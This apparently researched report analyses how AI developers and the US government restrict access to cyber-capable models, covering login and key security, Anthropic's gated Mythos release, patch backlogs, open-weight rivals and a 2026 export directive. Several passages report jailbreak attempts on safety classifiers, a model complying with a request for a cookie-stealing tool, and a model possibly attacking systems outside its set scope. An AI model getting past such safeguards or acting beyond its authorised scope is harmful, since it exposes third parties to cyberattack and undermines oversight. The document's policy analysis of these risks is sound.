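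A phishing-resistant login gives the employee no code to hand over, but an attacker may still get in through account recovery. If a service sends reset links by email, an attacker who controls the employee's inbox can bypass the strong login. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes how the company disabled passwords and recovery by email or text message to prevent this. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore accounts with this protection either, so an attacker cannot persuade them to do it, but an honest user who loses every key and backup is also locked out.

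The setting accepted physical keys and passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device. Some passkeys are synced across a user's devices through an account, so an attacker who takes over that account may also obtain the passkeys. This may be why OpenAI later required hardware keys for individuals. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* adds that such keys make it more expensive for criminals to collect and resell compromised accounts.

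Even a hardware key protects only the login itself. The browser then stores a cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in, and malware can copy it. OpenAI shortens sessions and alerts users to new logins, which gives an attacker less time but does not prevent the theft.

One of OpenAI's own examples involves this weakness. In August it published the models' responses to a request for a tool to bypass the Mac's password store and decrypt Chrome cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with and without Blue, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A Red customer may need such a tool for an authorised test, but a thief could use it to take over the kind of account the login rule protects.

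### API keys and approved addresses

Software cannot tap a physical key each time it uses a model, so it often uses an API key instead. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in shared code by accident. If a customer replaces its keys every week, a key left in last month's code no longer works.

If a thief is equally likely to steal a key at any time before it expires after seven days, the stolen key will work for another three and a half days on average. An attacker who remains inside the company's network can also steal the next key.

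Anthropic recommends replacing API keys with Workload Identity Federation. The customer's own identity service confirms a program's identity, and the program then receives a short-lived token. *Claude Platform documentation about Workload Identity Federation* (2026), a blog's summary of Anthropic's instructions, describes a schedule in which the program should get a new token 120 seconds before the old one expires and must get one 30 seconds before. The code contains no permanent key for a thief to find, but someone who controls the machine could still request tokens in the program's name.

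OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from a list of approved addresses, so a stolen key does not work from the thief's own computer. The thief has to send requests through the customer's network, where the customer has a chance to notice them. This doesn't help much if the attacker is already inside that network.

### Devices, networks and staff

Company-domain accounts make it easier to revoke access when people leave, because the employer controls their email addresses. Single sign-on lets an administrator cut off an employee's access to every connected service at once. It also makes the login system a more valuable target, since an attacker who takes it over can impersonate any employee.

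Company-controlled devices keep the model off home computers that may already have malware. The protection software on these devices is good at catching known malware but less reliable against new malware, which a model that can write exploits may make more common.

Outbound network controls limit which outside systems a computer can reach. They can stop malware from sending stolen data to an attacker, unless the malware uses a permitted connection. They can also contain the model itself. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model might do something its user did not intend. It advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, without access to sensitive systems or the open internet.

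Suppose the power company's tester asks a model to attack a test server, but the model attacks a supplier's server by mistake. The login rules don't help, because the tester logged in properly. A network restriction could block the attack, but testers sometimes need to reach a live system, and the restriction then has to leave a path open to it. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets, according to *GPT‑6 Cyber*. That training makes mistakes less likely but doesn't prevent them the way a blocked connection does.

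Background checks may reveal an applicant's criminal record or false employment history, but they won't identify someone with a clean record who later takes a bribe. Limiting the number of users helps against both insiders and stolen accounts, because each additional user is another person to bribe or deceive.

These user limits can greatly reduce the risk of a breach. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independent of the others. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one of *n* accounts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 22% with 25 users, 53% with 75 and 99% with 500. Real accounts are not independent, because one attack on a shared login system can compromise them all. Still, risk grows with the number of users, so Defense Access, which has no default limit, needs either secure logins or a model that attackers would gain less from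 stealing.

### Can a provider trust what customers sign?

Customers only attest to many of these controls, which leads to a serious objection:

1. A control protects access only if the customer actually has it.
2. For many controls, the provider has only the customer's word.
3. Organisations often overestimate or misreport their own security.
4. So the conditions provide less protection than they appear to.

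The audits of US health-care organisations and defence contractors support premise 3. Premise 2 is only partly true of AI programmes, because the provider runs the model and can enforce some conditions itself.

In Claude Console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. Anthropic can see whether a customer uses API keys and when those keys expire. On the upper tiers, it counts users, including every administrator. A customer that exceeds the user limit loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. OpenAI can check whether an individual has registered a hardware key and where requests come from. It verifies a customer's required security setup before the customer can use GPT-6 Cyber.

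But a provider cannot easily check whether a customer ran background checks, or whether a tester's laptop has working malware protection. It may also have to trust what a company says about its single sign-on, since the company's own system handles the login. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the controls that distinguish Red Team Access from Defense Access.

Providers reply that they also monitor how customers use the models. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance in return for models without filters. That is an overstatement, because Anthropic warns that they may still meet some refusals. Monitoring can catch a thief who uses a hospital's account to request ransomware. It is much less useful on the accounts with the most permissive models, such as a penetration tester's, because an intruder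 who asks for an exploit there is making a request the tester makes every day.

Anthropic and OpenAI can also withdraw access. This gives an honest customer a reason to protect its accounts, since losing the model could disrupt its work. It doesn't deter a thief, who loses only a stolen account and may already have what they wanted. Withdrawing access depends on someone noticing the problem, and neither company's guide reports how often access is withdrawn.

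Anthropic could get stronger assurance by asking testing firms for an outside audit as well as proof of skill. It already accepts outside assessments from in-house red teams, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, but a testing firm can instead qualify with recent public credit for finding a flaw. That credit is good evidence of skill but little evidence of how well the firm protects its own laptops. An audit would make sense because such firms may hold information about weaknesses at many clients, although smaller firms might struggle to pay for one.

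Providers can also withhold direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model themselves. In Claude Security, Mythos scans a customer's code for flaws, and the customer receives the findings and suggested repairs. Someone who steals the customer's login cannot use the scanner to ask Mythos for an attack on another company, though they might be able to read about flaws in the customer's code.

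OpenAI offers a similar arrangement through partners, whose trained staff operate the model and give customers the results. A small power company could use such a service without itself meeting the conditions for Red. Because the partner would hold access on behalf of many customers, its accounts would be more valuable to steal, and checking its security would be more important.

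## Gated releases: the case for giving defenders a head start

A gated release can give selected defenders time to prepare before attackers get a similar model. The main test of the idea so far is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The model finds and exploits software flaws much better than anything attackers have.
2. Selected defenders can use it to fix the flaws that matter most before attackers catch up.
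3. The gate keeps attackers away from the model in the meantime.
4. The gain outweighs the cost to everyone outside the gate.
5. So the developer should give the model to selected defenders first.

The second premise involves more than finding flaws. Someone also has to confirm that each flaw is real and write a fix, and users have to install it. If this takes longer than the head start, defenders end up with a long list of flaws that attackers can still use.

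### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which it chose who could use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

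The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running it that they could connect to. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

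Anthropic then widened access in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview, after meeting security requirements |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Existing users of Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards |
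| 21 August | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Code scans by Mythos 5, which return flaws and suggested fixes |

The June group included power, water and health-care organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It does not list the security requirements, so outsiders could not judge how well the new partners would protect their access. The closest public equivalent is the terms of the Specialized Access tier, to which Anthropic assigned Glasswing members in October, but the June requirements may have been different.

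The launch of Fable 5 ended the gate for most purposes after two months, apart from a suspension in June under a US export directive, but the gate on hacking remained. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those that appear to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

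The public release therefore depended on the classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to evade them. In a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade them and did not find a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people who use them.

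The scans introduced in August run in Claude Security, where customers cannot steer the model. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way, so that a hospital might receive an alert or a patch without writing a prompt. A person has to approve each patch before the customer applies it. Anthropic intends the scanner for code the customer owns, but a dishonest customer might scan open-source software that many other companies rely on, because anyone can copy it.

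### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A cyberattack usually requires someone to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that it was less clear how much better it was at finding flaws.

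Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equally good, partly because several tests used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and many of the benchmarks were too easy to separate them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AISI, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

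Epoch had no sufficiently hard benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 major organisations had published. In April the number was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

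Individual projects have also had mixed results. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

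The first premise is therefore well supported for exploits but uncertain for finding flaws. This supports keeping the model from attackers more than it supports the claim that defenders needed this particular model, since they could probably have found many flaws with public models and the same budget. Mythos Preview's skill with exploits does help defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch thinks the main benefit for defenders may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws to fix first, which saves people's time.

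### More flaws than people could fix

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them serious. Companies like Cloudflare can start repairing flaws in their own software at once, but Anthropic does not report how many of these the partners have fixed.

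More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Outside security firms check many of the model's findings before Anthropic reports them to the people who maintain each program. The maintainers then write the fix. On 2 November, the disclosure dashboard from Anthropic (2026) showed how few findings had got that far:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
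| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, so the stages are not a strict sequence. The total also includes findings by other Claude models. Even so, only about 12% of the reported flaws were known to have a fix almost seven months after the launch.

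The figures for May were similar, with fixes for 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic pointed out at the time that many reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. There may still be unannounced fixes, so the true number could be higher. But recency is a much weaker explanation for the November figures, unless most of the reports were again new.

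Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That figure presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it is weak evidence of how long the others would take.

Some of the flaws are also less serious than they first appear. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap about five months into the project. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck,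 also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger behind it showed 202.

Companies can move much faster when they fix their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The maintainers were short of people to check reports and write fixes, and a stronger model would not have solved that. In August Anthropic created a $35 million fund for open-source security, which pays in Claude credits. These can help maintainers draft and test fixes, but they don't pay for the time it takes to review them.

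Publishing a fix creates another risk. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before most users receive the update, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. With $1,000 worth of computing, the model turned Mozilla's published fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. These attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who just visited a malicious website.

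Fixing more flaws could temporarily help attackers unless software makers also deliver updates faster. Mozilla's 271 fixes protected users only after they received the new version of Firefox. The head start has probably made some important software safer, since Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first and large partners can update their own systems. In open-source software, it has so far mostly produced a backlog.

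### The leak on launch day

The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview on launch day, partly through a contractor's access, belonged to a private online chat about unreleased AI models. They showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. They reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch.

The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating reported access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for cyberattacks.

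The gate failed, but this did not by itself end the defenders' head start. The third premise requires the gate to keep out people who would use the model to cause serious harm, and these users apparently did not use it that way. The way the incident became public is worrying, because the group told a journalist, which a criminal gang or an intelligence agency would have no reason to do.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. Lindner also thinks China must have got hold of the model if an online chat group could, but that is a guess with no direct evidence to support it. His point about numbers is more convincing. Expanding access from about 50 organisations to about 200 gave more defenders the model but also gave attackers more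 accounts to target.

The security requirements for the organisations that joined in June could reduce that risk. They would not have prevented the April incident, which involved a supplier to Anthropic and not a Glasswing partner.

### How long the lead lasted

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which meant December 2026 at the earliest. It warned that some might release them without safeguards.

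Other American developers were already close to matching Mythos. On the day Anthropic announced it, OpenAI was finalising a similar model for limited release, according to a source cited in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By mid-year, SC Media reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in part of a web browser. OpenAI reserved the model's strongest security abilities for vetted users, so its progress did not necessarily help attackers.

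Models with downloadable weights threaten the head start more, because their developers cannot monitor users or cut off their access. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack.

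GLM-5.3 followed in August. By late September, Anthropic had concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Its analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model could build complete exploits on its own. Simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with the model's maker, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that its own safeguards work better. But a US government centre also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

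GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Abdullahi (2026) describes it as close in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level on Epoch's index with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out.

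There is less doubt about Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights became public in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April, so by November attackers could download a model at least roughly as capable as Mythos Preview.

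The head start therefore lasted about four months if GLM-5.3 was good enough to end it, and about seven if it ended with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first such models arrived sooner than Anthropic had estimated, though its estimate was for when "many" companies would have them. On either date, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known fix.

Keeping Mythos Preview gated for longer could not have stopped Z.ai or Moonshot from improving their models. Anthropic may have some influence over how quickly rivals catch up through distillation, which Fable's classifiers are meant to block. A developer that ends gated access early without such protection could shorten its own head start.

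### Was the delay worth much?

Anthropic warned in April that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked publicly in April. Lambert had expected more security incidents but no sudden collapse. GLM-5.3 had then been available for over a month with little public sign of a disaster.

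A wave of critical flaws in popular software, including the coding platform GitLab, followed soon afterwards. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the claim but is now nervous about it. A rise in published flaws may partly reflect defenders using better tools, and doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks. An exploit is also only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker would have to get people to visit a malicious website before they installed the update.

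If GLM-5.3 has done limited harm, it could be because these models are less dangerous than Anthropic feared, or because Glasswing partners had fixed the worst flaws in the most widely used software by August. Only the second explanation would suggest that the gate helped. The available evidence doesn't show which is right, because nobody released a comparable model without giving defenders a head start.

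The case for a gate does not depend on averting a catastrophe, however. Giving large software makers a few months to repair their products is useful even if an open release would only have increased the number of ordinary break-ins. How useful it is depends on how much everyone else loses by waiting.

### OpenAI's wider access

ABI Research, a market analysis firm, accepts that it is practical to give the model first to the largest software and security companies, whose flaws could affect the most people. But it argues that this adds to their advantage over smaller competitors, and that leaving out most governments gives regulators no early chance to update their standards.

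Outsiders benefit when a partner fixes software they also use. A small hospital running Microsoft products gets Microsoft's patches without joining Glasswing. But it gets no help with a booking system that a local company wrote for it, because neither the hospital nor the company can scan the system with the gated model. Sharing information can reduce this disadvantage. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic changed its rules to let partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

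Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI responded with a plan for much wider access. It introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests, and planned to expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Participants would have to pass identity checks, which would be stricter for more permissive models. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

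Wider access fits the evidence on fixing flaws, since organisations fix their own code much faster than volunteers fix shared code. But it also raises the risk of misuse through dishonest applications and stolen accounts. Narrow access makes most sense when a model is far more capable than anything else available, because attackers would then gain the most from a leak. Mythos Preview was further ahead of the alternatives than OpenAI's models were at the time, so the two companies faced somewhat different choices.

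The difference between the two companies' approaches was also smaller in practice than it sounded. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and had not yet given it to US government agencies. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A programme of 200 partners could not reach them, and by October Anthropic was taking applications for tiered access to Mythos models.

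## When the US government decides who gets a new model first

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first users of their new models themselves. In early June the US government set up a voluntary scheme to review some models before release and help choose who got them early. Ten days later it used binding export law to restrict two models that Anthropic's customers were already using.

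### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order leaves the threshold to the agencies, so outsiders cannot tell from the text which models it covers.

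The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If the model would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations that receive it before the public. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

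The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so the public could still wait for months after the government finishes its review on time.

The government's early access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These seem to bind the government, since it receives the model, but the order doesn't name a security standard or anyone to check compliance. It also doesn't specify whether agencies use the model on the developer's servers or receive a copy of the weights, which would need far stronger protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

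The order contains no security requirements for the trusted partners. Its stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. That is a reason to make a power company one of the first to get access, but the order doesn't require the company to protect its logins.

Under the order, a new clearinghouse would also coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which might reduce the kind of backlog that Mythos Preview produced. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

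The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow one.

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

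The reason was a reported flaw in Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein relays the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. In that account, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown it could get around the safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

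Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic argued that if such a flaw justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new models, because nobody knows how to make perfect safeguards.

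Whether the recall was justified depends mainly on how much an attacker could do with Fable that they could not already do with another public model. Anthropic made this comparison with GPT-5.5, although it had an obvious interest in the result. Sacks's description suggests a much greater danger but does not compare Fable with other models. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities, which is hard to explain if the recall was a purely technical judgement.

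The flaw also does not explain why the directive covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's approved users already worked without Fable's cyber safeguards, so a way around those safeguards gave them nothing new. The government may have had other concerns about these users, but Anthropic mentions none in its account of the letter.

Nationality was also a crude test of who might misuse the models. The directive would have allowed an American ransomware criminal to keep using Fable but barred a Canadian who used Mythos to protect a hospital. The general shutdown cut off such criminals too, but only because Anthropic had no quick way to apply the nationality rule.

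CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argues that the shutdown hurt network defenders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* goes further and claims that it made no one safer. That is too strong if Sacks was right about the flaw, since even a short suspension would then have kept a dangerous tool from attackers while Anthropic worked on a repair. But the suspension also did harm that would be hard to measure, because nobody knows which flaws defenders would have found and fixed in those weeks.

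### Two lists of approved users

Commerce partly reversed its decision two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the restrictions on Fable stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

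The annex covered more than 100 companies and institutions, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The reported passages do not describe these safeguards or what an organisation had to do to get on the list.

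Mythos 5, the less restricted model, therefore came back before the public version. This makes sense if Commerce relied on choosing trustworthy users rather than on the model's refusals, although a trustworthy user's password can still be stolen.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, also to a restricted list. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, had asked it to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

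OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had thought it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been planning an "open access launch".

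Accounts of the approval process differ slightly. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes a group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI kept officials informed. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report OpenAI's explanation that it shared names and the government gave feedback, and that the first users were customers the government had approved. OpenAI drew up the list, but the government probably had a veto in practice.

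The preview covered three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public. OpenAI also reported that all three models' cyber skills improved when they reasoned for longer, so the government may have had grounds for caution about Terra too. But the case for restricting a model is weaker when customers can already use one that performs about as well.

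OpenAI rated Sol below "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level that GPT-6 Astra later reached. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for releasing Sol in phases. It still objected to the government's part in the process, saying that this should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

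The restrictions on both companies ended within weeks. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to keep these commitments or if circumstances change.

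Anthropic also promised government partners early access to models that advance capabilities in security-sensitive areas, according to The Decoder. It set up a 24-hour team to monitor reports of new ways to bypass its safeguards, and invited security researchers to submit them. These measures address the reported flaw more directly than the nationality rule did. They are also conditions on the developer, which is the only party that can repair a safeguard.

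On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Officials had roughly a month to study the model before the limited preview, which lasted about two weeks. This sequence is close to the one in the executive order, although the framework the order called for did not yet exist.

### The legal authority for the directive

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation would require. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

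Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

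The military-intelligence rule fits the directive poorly. Commerce applied the ban to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The provision on emerging technology is broader, but the directive still depends on treating the use of a hosted model as an export:

1. Commerce can require a licence for exports of controlled technology.
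2. Releasing such technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States.
3. Letting a foreign national use a hosted model releases the model's technology.
4. So Commerce can require a licence before a foreign national uses the model.

Premise 2 is the established deemed-export rule, but Premise 3 is much less well established. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

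The department could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which is sometimes possible but takes a lot of work. The deemed-export rule still doesn't cover the running version, so it would be odd to treat a model more strictly because someone might copy part of it through a huge number of questions. Distillation is a good reason to monitor customers who send suspicious volumes of requests, but not to treat a single question from a foreign student as an export.

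Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law reaches this far. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. The House would have had less reason to pass it if Commerce already had that power.

Rozenshtein suggests another legal theory. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer might contain such information, for example about equipment for cyberattacks. Each answer clearly reaches the user, so this theory avoids the difficulty with premise 3. But the directive restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

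The legal case would be strongest for a rule about the weights, because a foreign employee who works with them directly has access to the technology itself. But such a rule would not affect ordinary users, and it might keep some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the flaw that worried the government.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, considered the legal basis plausible. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls that basis "novel and uncertain". A company named Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

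The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees a "stark contradiction" between the directive and the executive order's promise not to require licences. That is a fair political criticism, but the two can legally coexist. The clause containing the promise limits only how agencies may read one section of the order, and another section preserves their existing powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Joining the voluntary framework therefore doesn't protect a developer from export controls.

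### The framework of August

The government's role appeared to grow in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter. The White House maintained that participation was "voluntary".

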